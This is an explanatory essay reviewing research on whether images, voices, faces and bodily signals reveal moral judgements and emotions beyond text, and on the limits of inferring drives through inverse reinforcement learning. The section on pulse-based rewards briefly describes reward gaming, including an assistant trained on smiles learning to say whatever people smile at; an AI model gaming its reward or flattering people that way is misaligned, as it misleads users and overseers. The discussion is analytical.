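Photographs predict people's moral judgements of images much better than captions do, and adding the caption to the photograph makes almost no difference. Zhu and colleagues conclude that text alone cannot capture the detail of these judgements, but they tested only short machine-generated captions. One sentence about a soldier hugging a child leaves out the child's expression and the state of the street behind them. The model's weights also came from human ratings, so the reversal argument applies here too, since ratings from people who admired cruelty would have produced an equally accurate model.

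It is also a bit surprising that so much of the moral rating can be predicted from a photograph. The ratings are probably predictable because many of the pictures have a fairly obvious subject. Even single words did tolerably well, with "police" and "saluting" among those linked to authority, and "explosion" among those linked to care. All the versions predicted fairness and purity less accurately than the other concerns. Fairness depends on facts outside the frame. For example, a photograph of one child with two cakes and another with none does not show who baked them.

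### One dilemma in three formats

Unlike a regression fitted to a single task, a chatbot that accepts pictures answers moral questions using whatever it learned in training, and adding a picture can make its answers worse. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) describes the Moral Dilemma Simulation, which can generate the same dilemma in several formats, so that any change in a model's answer should come from the format.

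For the experiment on numbers of lives, it worked like this:

1. The researchers chose nine dilemmas in which acting saves one group of people and sacrifices another.
2. They kept the characters as neutral as possible and varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost, from 1:10 to 10:1.
3. The program wrote a description of each case and drew a matching scene in the style of a sandbox video game, with the description printed inside the picture.
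4. In the text version, the model received only a written description and decided whether to act.
5. In the caption version, the model first described the picture and copied out the words in it. It then made its decision from its own notes.
6. In the image version, the model received the picture and decided directly.

A model's answers should change between the text and caption versions if richer detail is the problem, and between the caption and image versions if visual input is the problem.

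With text, most of the models became more willing to act as the number of lives saved rose. Llama 3.2 90B acted about 10% of the time when ten people would die to save one, and about 60% of the time when one would die to save ten. Results with captions were much the same. With pictures, the number of lives saved often made little difference, and Llama acted 30% to 35% of the time whatever the numbers were. LLaVA 34B, an older research model, acted in about 10% of cases with text but in nearly all cases with pictures, regardless of the numbers.

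Yang and colleagues found other changes in a larger set of 23 dilemmas. They estimated how much a feature of the dilemma raised or lowered a model's tendency to act. A negative figure means the feature discouraged action.

| Model and feature of the case | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B: acting uses harm to one person as the means of saving others | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
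| LLaVA 34B: acting benefits the decision-maker | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |

Models that strongly favoured saving humans over animals, or the young over the old, in the text version had much weaker preferences in the image version. In a version of the trolley problem, where acting diverts harm from one group to another, the characters' race, sex and profession accounted for 95% of what drove Qwen3-VL 8B's choices with pictures, up from 58% with captions. The number of lives at stake accounted for under 5% with pictures, down from about 22% with captions.

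Yang and colleagues compare this to the psychological distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow deliberation, and suggest that pictures push models towards the fast kind. They also offer a more ordinary explanation, that developers have done most of their safety training with text. Gemini 2.5 Flash's pattern of refusals fits this second explanation, since it often refused to answer the text and caption versions but almost never refused the image version.

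The flat curves may also show that models use text poorly when it reaches them as part of a picture. The researchers checked that every model could copy the printed words with over 95% accuracy, but a model that can read a sentence on request may still not use it when making a decision. The caption version removes the picture, but it also has the model write out the problem before deciding. Asking a model to copy out the words while keeping the picture in view would help separate the effects of these two changes. If the curve became steep again, the picture itself is very unlikely to be the distraction.

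The scenes are also simple drawings with text on them, very unlike what a household robot's camera would record. Most of the six models were small or already old in March 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to the numbers fairly consistently in all three formats, and the larger of two Qwen models was more consistent than the smaller, so the problem doesn't affect every model that accepts pictures, and developers can probably reduce it. The experiment also measures each model's consistency between formats, not its closeness to people, who might also respond less to numbers if they saw the victims.

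Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 openly available vision-language models in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* and found that pressure through text changed the models' moral verdicts more often than misleading visual cues did.

### Several actions in the same picture

A fairer test of what images add would use cases where people say the picture affected their judgement. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) contains 21,977 cases, each pairing a written action with one of 8,444 computer-generated pictures. Three people rated how morally acceptable each action was from 1 to 5, and said whether they had based their judgement on the text, the picture or both. They reported using the picture in about four fifths of the cases.

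One picture shows a visibly overheated person in a public place in daylight, with a concerned older adult nearby. One action paired with it is accepting an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. This sounds risky when described only in words, but people who saw the picture rated it as neutral. Another action paired with the same picture is pressuring someone to drink from an opened bottle, which is plainly wrong even without the picture. A model should rate accepting the water above pressuring someone to drink.

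Each picture comes with several actions, so Park and colleagues could test whether models rank those actions in the same order as people do. They counted only pairs of actions whose average human ratings differed by at least one point. Six models, each tested with three styles of prompt, scored between 0.53 and 0.62, where guessing would score 0.50. The newest, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better than much smaller open models. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help.

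The best model's score of 0.62 should be judged against that of an individual person, because people also disagree with one another. When the researchers compared each rater with the other two, the single rater agreed with the pair's ordering 72% of the time. The best model was therefore about ten points short of an individual person, a real gap but a smaller one than its distance from a perfect score. The gap remained when the researchers removed the cases on which raters disagreed most. On one such subset, people reached 0.80 and the best model 0.66.

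The problem did not show up on a standard measure of ranking quality, where all six models scored at least 0.93. More than half of the actions had average ratings that rounded to 4 or 5, so broadly sensible ratings may be enough to score well. The models were weakest at comparing actions that depended on different kinds of evidence, such as one that can be judged from the picture alone and one that requires both the picture and the text.

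Park and colleagues also used a second model to judge whether each model's written explanations made the picture necessary to the verdict or merely described it. In cases where people had relied on the picture, between 54% and 79% of explanations did not depend on it. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate, although it almost never invented visual details. The judging model agreed with human judges only 72% of the time, so these percentages are approximate, but a more direct check gave a similar result. When the researchers replaced the picture with a grey patch, the model's rating often stayed the same, even where its explanation had seemed to depend on the picture. Removing the text changed ratings more often.

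The annotators were English speakers in Britain and the United States, and the pictures were synthetic. The ordering scores were about equally low for pictures from two image generators, so a flaw in one generator probably doesn't explain the low scores.

Pictures seemed to have too much influence in the Moral Dilemma Simulation and too little in *MM-SCALE*. The position of the words may explain both results. In *MM-SCALE*, the model received the action as ordinary text, and the text dominated. In the image version of the simulation, the words were part of the picture, and the numbers in them lost much of their effect. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that misleading arguments changed fewer verdicts when they appeared inside the image than in the prompt. If this explanation is right, current vision-language models base their moral judgements mostly on text that they receive as text, and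 a picture of an overheated person does too little to make them see a stranger's bottle of water as help. Researchers could test this by giving models and people the same written dilemma with and without a photograph, then comparing how each group's answers change.

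## What do voices, faces and recordings of the body reveal about inner states?

Whether a camera, microphone or pulse sensor can supply what a written account leaves out depends on how closely its signal follows what a person feels, and on whether a model that receives the signal uses it. Many people assume that a face shows what someone feels, for example in a photograph of an overheated person.

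### How often an angry person scowls

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed more than 1,000 published findings on anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear and surprise, and challenged the common belief that facial movements readily reveal emotions. Barrett explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* that angry people scowl about 25% of the time on average, and at other times may cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp. The popular article *Darwin Was Wrong* puts the rate of scowling at about 35% for people in urban cultures.

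An AI system analyzing video has to work backward from a scowl to whether the person is angry, and people also scowl when they are concentrating or have gas. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone is angry for 5% of the day, and scowls for 30% of that time and 5% of the rest. In 1,000 minutes, they would scowl for 15 minutes while angry and 47.5 minutes while not, so they would be angry for only 24% of the time they spent scowling. A scowl would therefore be real evidence of anger, raising its probability from 5% to 24%, but a system that reported anger at every scowl would be wrong about three times in four.

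People who think expressions reliably reveal feelings can appeal to display rules, the social habits that lead people to hide bad feelings in company. The findings of *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy* (Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner, 2009) fit this explanation. The study filmed people talking about good and bad events in their lives. When the event was bad, speakers who described themselves as more emotionally expressive showed more intense feeling in their faces and bodies (a correlation of 0.57). When it was good, expressiveness made no difference to what they showed, perhaps because nearly everyone smiles in company. So a face may be quite informative when someone isn't hiding their feelings, but a camera can't detect when that is.

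Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* describes a study of famous actors portraying emotions. The actors used a variety of faces for the same emotion, and similar faces did not reliably express the same one. Actors presumably want their audience to understand them, so concealment doesn't fully explain why faces are an unreliable guide to emotion.

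Some states, such as pain, may be easier to see. In *Empathy for pain persists across live two-way video interactions*, observers watched people in pain over a video call or on a recording and rated the pain from 0 to 100. Their ratings correlated with the sufferers' own at about 0.65.

### Words, tone and sight compared

Psychologists use the term empathic accuracy for the ability to work out what another person is thinking and feeling from moment to moment. To measure it, they film someone, ask that person what they thought or felt at particular points, and then compare strangers' guesses with the person's own report.

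For *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, Hall and Schmid Mast (2007) filmed pairs of students arguing for eight minutes about which recent films had been most influential. Whoever got more of their choices onto the final list won $2. The speakers then watched the recording and stopped it wherever they remembered having a thought or feeling, such as "bored", "beaten" or "Stop going so fast". Other students received 16 short clips as full video, sound only, a transcript or silent video, and guessed in writing what the speaker had been thinking or feeling. Each guess could earn up to two points.

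This method may favour words, because both the guesses and the correct answers were written, and the speakers had just listened to themselves talking. Zaki and colleagues avoided written answers by having speakers watch their own recordings and move a slider between "very negative" and "very positive" to show how they had felt. Viewers used the same slider to show how they thought the speaker felt, and the researchers correlated the two sets of ratings over time.

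| What people received | Hall and Schmid Mast: score out of 32 | Zaki and colleagues: correlation with speakers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and picture | 9.06 | 0.47 |
| Sound only | 8.86 | 0.31 |
| Transcript only | 6.12 | |
| Silent picture | 4.15 | 0.21 |

People are not very good at inferring what others think and feel, even with every cue available. Shuffling students' answers among the clips still gave an average of 1.89 points, and students who watched silent video scored only a couple of points above that chance level. Sound helped more than sight in both experiments, which weakens the case that cameras can supply what text leaves out about human values. Tone appears to matter as well as words, since students who heard the argument did better than those who read it. Part of that difference may come from the task, though, because reading a transcript is harder work, as Hodges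 and Kezer point out in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (2021).

Adding the picture to the sound made almost no difference to the written guesses, but it raised the slider correlation from 0.31 to 0.47. This may be because the slider records only how good or bad the speaker felt. In Hodges and Kezer's example, a woman who looks happy in a bar may be glad that a hard day's work is over, or pleased that the person next to her is flirting. Her face may show that she is happy, but to learn what she values, a system needs the reason, which she is more likely to reveal in words.

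With only the transcript, students scored about two thirds as high as they did with the full video, which is fairly good for text. But the students had been bored and had lost arguments before, and they could use those memories to fill in what the transcript left out. The experiment measures what a transcript conveys to people with feelings, which may be more than it conveys to a language model.

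Being good at naming expressions also seems to be different from knowing what people feel. In *Emotion recognition accuracy only weakly predicts empathic accuracy in a standard paradigm*, Flykt, Dewari and colleagues (2023) tested 101 people on both and found little connection. This is a reason for caution about machines too, because most tests of emotion recognition have a model label a clip.

### Do audio models hear tone?

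Tone matters most when it contradicts the words. In one example from *When Tone and Words Disagree* (2026), someone says angrily, "Well done—now we're both trapped," and OpenAI's speech model Whisper classifies the speaker as happy. People seldom make this mistake. Research reviewed in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) found that listeners cannot fully ignore either the words or the tone, and that tone often has more influence on the emotion they hear.

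Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested this with several thousand multiple-choice questions. Some recordings had bland words, such as "It's eleven o'clock", in an emotional voice. In others, the words and tone agreed, or conflicted as in sarcasm. A last group had only wordless sounds, such as laughs and sighs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall. The last column gives the score for always choosing the most common emotion in the recordings.

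| Recording | Transcript only | Sound only | Sound and transcript | Always the most common emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional tone | 96.6 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 16.9 |
| Words and tone agree | 38.8 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 26.5 |
| Words and tone conflict | 31.8 | 36.9 | 42.6 | 39.0 |
| Laughs, sighs and similar sounds | | 15.7 | | 32.6 |

The 96.6% is less impressive than it looks, because "neutral" is always the correct answer for a bland sentence without its sound. With sound, Gemini got about a third of these recordings right, twice what it would get by always naming the most common emotion, so it evidently uses some information from the sound. It still answered "neutral" far too often. Adding the transcript lowered another model's score, Qwen2.5-Omni's, from 34.0% to 19.8%. On laughs and sighs, no model scored above 22.7%, which is less than it would have got by giving the same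 answer every time.

Chen and colleagues conclude that these models rely more on the words than on how they are spoken. That fits most of the results, although Gemini also did poorly when the words and tone agreed, scoring only 38.8% from a transcript alone. The questions may explain some of the low scores, since they offered up to ten emotions, including similar ones such as anger and frustration.

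A deeper problem is how these tests define the correct answer. Many of the recordings come from actors, so the correct answer is the emotion the actor was trying to convey, which the actor may not have felt. Other tests rely on observers' opinions. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, for example, Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the emotions in 450 remarks from therapy sessions, and its agreement with six human raters averaged 0.74, where 1 would be perfect. This is good agreement, but the raters were also guessing what the clients felt. If a client hid his fear from them, the model would probably have missed it too.

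Good scores on standard tests can also hide a dependence on words. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) compared eight approaches to recognising emotion in speech. Most did well on three established sets of recordings but lost accuracy on a new set in which tone and words conflict. In one new recording, a soldier sounds terrified as he leaves a loving message for his parents before a suicide mission.

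### Hearing distress and hanging up

A model may recognise a tone and still ignore it when deciding what to do. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four commercial speech-to-speech systems. In one scenario, the system plays an emergency dispatcher returning a dropped call, and the caller tearfully insists that nothing is wrong. In another, a frightened customer authorises a bank transfer of $8,400. In the third, a caller agrees with heavy sarcasm to volunteer at a food drive. The researchers made all the voices with speech software, and five listeners confirmed that the emotions were audible.

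All four systems hung up on the crying caller in every run, just as they did when the caller was calm. They approved the frightened customer's transfer in 19 of 20 runs and enrolled the sarcastic volunteer in all 20. Yet three of the four could usually detect these emotions when the researchers asked about them directly. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus reported the emotion in all 20 trials when it was present and in none when it was absent. The fourth system, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, misjudged tone even when asked, and labelled the sincere volunteer sarcastic every time.

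This resembles what Chlapanis and colleagues found with written words, where models rated the emotion in a word accurately but seldom mentioned it unasked.

Instructions helped in the bank scenario but hardly at all in the emergency call. When the researchers told the systems not to act on words alone if the voice signalled distress or coercion, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live referred the frightened customer's transfer to other staff in all five runs, and GPT Realtime 2 and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus did so in four. In the emergency call, the systems remarked on the caller's distress more often when given the same instruction, but they still hung up in 19 of 20 runs. Telling the systems only to pay attention to the voice was less useful, and GPT Realtime 2 then became suspicious of calm customers as often as of frightened ones.

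The experiment is small, with five runs per condition, and Bartelds and colleagues took the expected responses from professional guidance without testing human operators. A real recruiter might well enrol a sarcastic volunteer to avoid a scene, but ending the emergency call is much harder to defend. *Hear2Act* (2026) uses a larger set of 480 scenarios, each with one version where the user's words carry the important information and another where tone carries it. Comparing the two versions can distinguish a failure to recognise tone from a general failure to help.

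Bartelds and colleagues describe two causes that other researchers have proposed. Developers often build audio models by adapting text models, and the adapted models may still rely mainly on words. The audio encoder may also lose much of the vocal detail before the language model receives it. Neither cause involves lacking a body or feelings, and developers could address both with different training or a different design.

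### Moving dots

Posture and movement also carry information. In a point-light display, a dozen or so dots mark a person's joints against a dark background. Once the dots move, people easily recognise a human figure and can often tell what the person is doing, what they intend, and even who they are. This has been surprisingly difficult for models. When Kadambi and colleagues showed a model a slightly rotated display, it answered that the image seemed to be a constellation. Gemini 2.0 failed to identify human figures even in displays with exaggerated limb positions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, though small rotations could still make it fail, and models still performed well below people on moving displays.

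Kadambi and colleagues think people succeed because they are experts in moving their own bodies. *Mu rhythm suppression over sensorimotor regions is associated with greater empathic accuracy* gives this idea slight support. The mu rhythm is a pattern of electrical activity over the brain's movement areas, and it weakens when people move or watch others move. In one experiment, a weaker rhythm was more strongly associated with better guesses about a speaker's feelings when people watched silent video than when they had sound. But this difference did not appear in an earlier experiment in the same paper, and the link within the silent condition narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

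Having a body may help people read movement, particularly when they have no words to go on, but this doesn't show that a body is necessary. Gemini improved considerably between versions 2.0 and 2.5 without one, and Kadambi and colleagues expect more training and better designs to help. Both versions are now old, so we can't infer much from their failures about how well current models interpret moving dots.

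### One recording as data and as reward

Sensors on the body can pick up changes that a camera misses, such as the narrowing of blood vessels in the fingers when someone is frightened. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, used this response to train a simulated car. Their experiment is old and small, but it makes the difference between data and reward unusually clear, because the same recording served as both:

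1. Four people each drove around a virtual maze for about 20 minutes. A sensor on one finger measured the size of each pulse beat, which shrinks when the body diverts blood away from the hands in response to a threat. The researchers matched the pulse to what the driver could see at the time.
2. A neural network learned to predict the size of the pulse from the view, on a scale from 0 (most stressed) to 1. Here, the recording was data. Training reduced the network's errors and did nothing else.
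3. The researchers put the trained network into a car that drove itself. For each new view, the network estimated how large a human driver's pulse would be.
4. The car received that estimate as part of its reward. It tried different steering angles, and a learning algorithm strengthened the choices that led to more reward over time.

McDuff and Kapoor combined the two parts of the reward like this:

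total reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse

The task reward could be the car's speed, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the task counts. Suppose the car can race along a wall, with a task reward of 0.9 and a predicted pulse of 0.2, or drive more slowly down the middle, with a task reward of 0.5 and a predicted pulse of 0.8. If λ is 1, the pulse doesn't count and the car learns to race. If λ is 0.25, the total reward is 0.375 for racing and 0.725 for driving down the middle, so the car learns to stay away from the wall.

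If an engineer reverses the pulse term, the car earns more when a driver would be more stressed, so racing earns 0.825 and the safer route earns 0.275. The car now takes the more dangerous option, even though the recording, the network and the accuracy of its predictions are unchanged, because the predictions affect the car's behaviour only through its reward.

In the actual experiment, cars trained on a mixture of the two rewards learned faster than cars trained on the task reward alone. They also avoided collisions sooner, probably because the pulse reward fell as the car approached a wall, whereas the crash penalty came only after impact. When the pulse reward made up nearly all of the mixture, the cars stayed safe by hardly moving. Another version, which began with only the pulse reward and gradually replaced it with the task reward, avoided crashes better than the best fixed mixture.

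To check whether the network had simply learned to measure the distance to the nearest wall, the researchers trained another car with a reward based on that exact distance. The car with the pulse reward did better. They suggest that the network had also learned about other dangers, such as turning too fast in a tight space. It is less certain how well the network predicted the pulse. Its predictions were clearly better than random guesses, but always guessing the driver's average would have been a harder baseline to beat.

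### Is a pulse close enough to fear?

The main objection to this method is that a pulse correlates with fear but does not capture its meaning. A driver's blood vessels may narrow from fear, but also from surprise or cold, and a passenger on a roller coaster may show much the same response while enjoying it. *Darwin Was Wrong* claims more generally that bodily responses and brain activity vary as much within a single emotion as facial expressions do. If so, replacing the finger sensor with a brain scanner would not remove the problem. McDuff and Kapoor themselves describe the predicted pulse as an indicator of situations that go with high arousal, and say they were not trying to imitate biology.

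A defender can reply that training needs only a signal that is right often enough. The car can benefit from a signal that usually changes before a crash, even if it has no concept of fear. Animals also rely on imperfect correlates. Sweetness usually indicates energy in food, so an appetite for it was useful, even though saccharin tastes sweet and provides no energy.

This reply is convincing for driving in a maze. It becomes weaker as the system gets better at finding ways to earn the reward, because the system can then raise the signal without producing what the signal normally indicates. The cars that kept the predicted pulse calm by barely moving are a mild example. McDuff and Kapoor also mention an earlier project in which a sketch-drawing program used people's smiles as feedback, and its sketches did get more positive expressions from viewers. This seems harmless for sketches, but an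 assistant that learned from smiles might do well by saying whatever people smile at politely.

A reward also has to reflect valence, or whether an experience feels good or bad. The pulse shows how excited the body is but gives little information about valence. McDuff and Kapoor supplied the valence themselves by deciding that a small pulse should count as bad. That was reasonable for these drivers, all of whom reported some stress. But if the drivers had enjoyed near misses, the same rule would have taught the car to avoid them.

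## Can any record of behaviour reveal the drives behind it?

McDuff and Kapoor decided that a small pulse should count as bad, because their recordings could not settle it. Inverse reinforcement learning is a more ambitious method for inferring from people's behaviour what counts as good or bad for them. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for the behaviour that produces the most reward, while the inverse version starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would make it sensible.

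Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. One use they intended was to find out what a natural system is optimising. For a person or an animal, that is close to identifying drives, so the method's limits affect what any model could learn about drives from records of behaviour.

### The setup in symbols

The notation here largely follows Amin and Singh in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016):

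- S is the set of states, or situations, such as being at a desk or in a kitchen.
- A is the set of actions, such as walking or drinking.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that comes one step later counts γ times as much.
- R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′.
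- π (pi) is the policy, the rule by which the person chooses an action in each state.

The person tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward from the first step, r₁ the reward from the second, and so on. Reinforcement learning finds the policy π from the reward function R, while inverse reinforcement learning finds R from π or from a sample of the person's choices. The other quantities are usually known in both cases.

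One popular method treats R as a weighted sum of features, such as the amount of water drunk and the distance walked, and assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones. The algorithm predicts behaviour from its current weights, then adjusts them until the predicted and observed behaviour contain the same average amount of each feature. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) reviews how researchers use this and related methods to infer travellers' preferences from their routes.

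Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that the reason to look for a person's actual rewards is to predict what the person will do when circumstances are different. If circumstances never changed, copying the behaviour would be simpler and would work well.

### Different rewards, the same best behaviour

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, changes only the units, which Amin and Singh compare to counting in cents instead of dollars. A reward of zero for everything also fits any behaviour, since someone who cares about nothing has no reason to choose one action over another.

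In a less trivial case, a man at his desk can walk to the kitchen for a glass of water or finish the cold coffee in front of him. The water is worth 10 to him, the coffee 6 and the walk 0, and his discount factor is 0.9. Because the water comes one step later, going to the kitchen is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so he goes.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one can add a particular kind of extra reward without changing the best behaviour. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace R with

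R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is called potential shaping. The potentials can be any numbers, except that an end state must have a potential of 0. In the table, the desk has a potential of 2 and the kitchen has a potential of 10.

| | Reward under R | Reward under R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Walking from desk to kitchen | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 |
| Drinking the water in the kitchen | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0 |
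| Drinking the coffee at the desk | 6 | 6 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = 4 |
| Total for going to the kitchen | 9 | 7 |
| Total for staying with the coffee | 6 | 4 |

Both totals have fallen by 2, the potential of the desk, so the kitchen's total is still 3 higher. The difference stays the same for any potentials, because whatever the formula adds when the man enters a state, it subtracts when he leaves. Only the potential of his starting point remains, which is the same whatever he does.

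The man gets all his reward from drinking water under R, but from setting off for the kitchen under R′. He can't collect more under R′ by pacing up and down, because going back to the desk would reduce his reward by 8.2. Engineers find potential shaping useful because it lets them add hints that speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. But it also makes drives harder to identify, because the man's choices fit both descriptions equally well.

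Cao and colleagues show how much about a person's rewards behaviour leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. Knowing how often the person takes each action in each state supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, behaviour therefore fixes 300 numbers out of 400, leaving one undetermined for each state. This calculation assumes someone who usually, but not always, takes the better action. Someone who always took the best action would reveal even less, because the observer would learn which action was best but not by how much.

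Recent work has extended this result. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the problem is "not a quirk of any particular estimator", so a better algorithm would not remove it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar limit for much more general sets of states and actions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows how to get a single answer by adding a constraint. But the constraint only picks one of the reward functions that fit the behaviour, and it may not be the person's own.

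### When the ambiguity matters

One could object that R′ describes the same thirst as R, with the pleasure moved from drinking to anticipation. For many purposes that objection is fair. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares what different kinds of data leave uncertain with what different uses require. If the aim is to find the best behaviour in the environment where the data came from, the ambiguity in most kinds of data doesn't matter, because every reward function that fits the data leads to the same best behaviour.

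Ambiguity about which reward function explains a person's behaviour can do a lot of harm once the environment changes. Suppose a vending machine drops water or juice with equal probability, and a woman presses the button whenever she passes. Her choices might show that a press is worth 5 to her on average, but water could be worth 10 and juice 0, or the other way round. If the owner then stocks only juice, the first reward function predicts that she will walk past, and the second predicts that she will keep pressing.

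Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. When rewards depend on what an action leads to, the data may put essentially no limit on the inferred rewards wherever a new environment works differently from the one where the data was collected. A model could therefore predict people's choices well under familiar conditions and still be badly wrong about the drives that would determine their choices under new ones.

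### Wants and planning together

All of this assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Real people forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge the odds. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore separate what a person wants from how the person turns wants into actions. They call the second part a planner, p. It takes a reward function and produces a policy:

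p(R) = π.

An observer sees only the behaviour π and has to work out both the planner p and the reward function R. This is a bit like trying to identify two numbers when you know only that their product is 12. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π.

The table gives five explanations of the man who goes to the kitchen.

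| What he wants | How he plans | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Sensibly, with ordinary human failings | (p, R) |
| Nothing | He behaves as he does regardless of what he wants | (p_π, 0) |
| At each moment, to do exactly what he does | He takes whichever action is most rewarding right now | (p_g, R_π) |
| At each moment, not to do what he does | He takes whichever action is least rewarding right now | (−p_g, −R_π) |
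| To avoid water | As badly as the first man plans well | (−p, −R) |

All five explanations predict the same actions in every situation, so watching him for longer, or in more places, cannot show which is right. But they differ greatly in what would help him. For example, a machine that accepted the last explanation would try to keep water away from him.

Scientists always have more than one theory that fits their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and reason as follows:

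1. Running a planner on its reward function gives the man's behaviour. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. The explanations in the middle three rows need little more than a program for his behaviour plus a few short instructions, so they are among the simplest possible.
3. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes almost no extra code, so wanting water and wanting to avoid it are about equally simple.
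4. A realistic explanation has to specify human failings in detail. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The realistic explanation is therefore probably more complicated than the odd ones.

The first three steps are fairly secure, as long as the programming language can express such operations briefly. The last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. But even without it, simplicity gives no reason to prefer the explanation that the man wants water to the explanation that he wants to avoid it.

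People already have beliefs about human beings that lead them to reject the explanation that a man drinks water in order to avoid it, so its implausibility is no reason to dismiss the result. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions. These assumptions are about what people are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour, and observation alone cannot supply them.

Most practical methods assume that people act rationally apart from random slips. This assumption rules out the strangest explanations of behaviour, but it fails when mistakes follow a pattern. If someone means to drink more water but forgets every afternoon, such a method would infer that they don't much want to. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from the resulting purchases that they really like the products.

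### Thirst, habit or politeness

The same difficulty arises in everyday life, even when all the explanations are ordinary. Suppose a guest comes to a meeting every Tuesday, and each time the host pours a glass of water and the guest drinks it. The guest may be thirsty, may always drink whatever is on the table, or may not want to seem rude.

A sharper video would help if these motives looked different, for instance if thirsty guests gulped. But Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from a source of data is at least as ambiguous as the source. A video, a transcript and a log of the guest's arm movements all record the same behaviour, so if two motives produce identical behaviour, we can't use any of these records to tell which motive the guest had. A blood sensor could add evidence beyond behaviour by showing that the guest is short of water, but the guest may still be drinking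 out of politeness.

Changing the conditions is much more useful. The table shows roughly what each motive predicts, if it is the only one at work.

| Change | Thirst | Habit | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guest has gone seven hours without a drink | Drinks more | Drinks the usual amount | Drinks the usual amount |
| The guest has just drunk a litre of water | Hardly touches the glass | Drinks the usual amount | Drinks enough to satisfy the host |
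| The water is there, but nobody offers it | Drinks | Drinks | Leaves it |

Varying how long the guest has gone without water separates thirst from the other two motives, and leaving out the offer separates politeness from habit. If the guest has mixed motives, the size of each change in behaviour gives some idea of how much each motive contributes.

Long recordings of everyday life contain some of this variation, since people sometimes arrive thirsty. But on a hot day the guest is thirstier and the host is probably more insistent, so either could explain why the guest drinks more. An experimenter can change one condition while holding the other fixed.

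The recording also has to include the conditions that affect what the person wants. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that when data leave out part of a person's state, the inferred reward can absorb the effects of the missing part. If the log doesn't include how long the guest has gone without a drink, an algorithm will tend to give water one fixed value, much as the word norms give "water" a single rating.

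Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to experiments of this kind. A guest who wanted to avoid water, but consistently chose actions that defeated that goal, would produce every result in the "Thirst" column. The test can identify thirst, but only with the very modest assumption that people generally drink to get water and not to avoid it.

### What a change of environment can settle

Amin and Singh show how much experiments can reveal about an agent's rewards if we assume it acts optimally. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square, x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at y, a square it sometimes passes on the way. Its routes in this maze fit both possibilities. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route shows that y is rewarding too. In another maze, where x is at least 11 steps away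 and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which gives some idea of how the two rewards compare.

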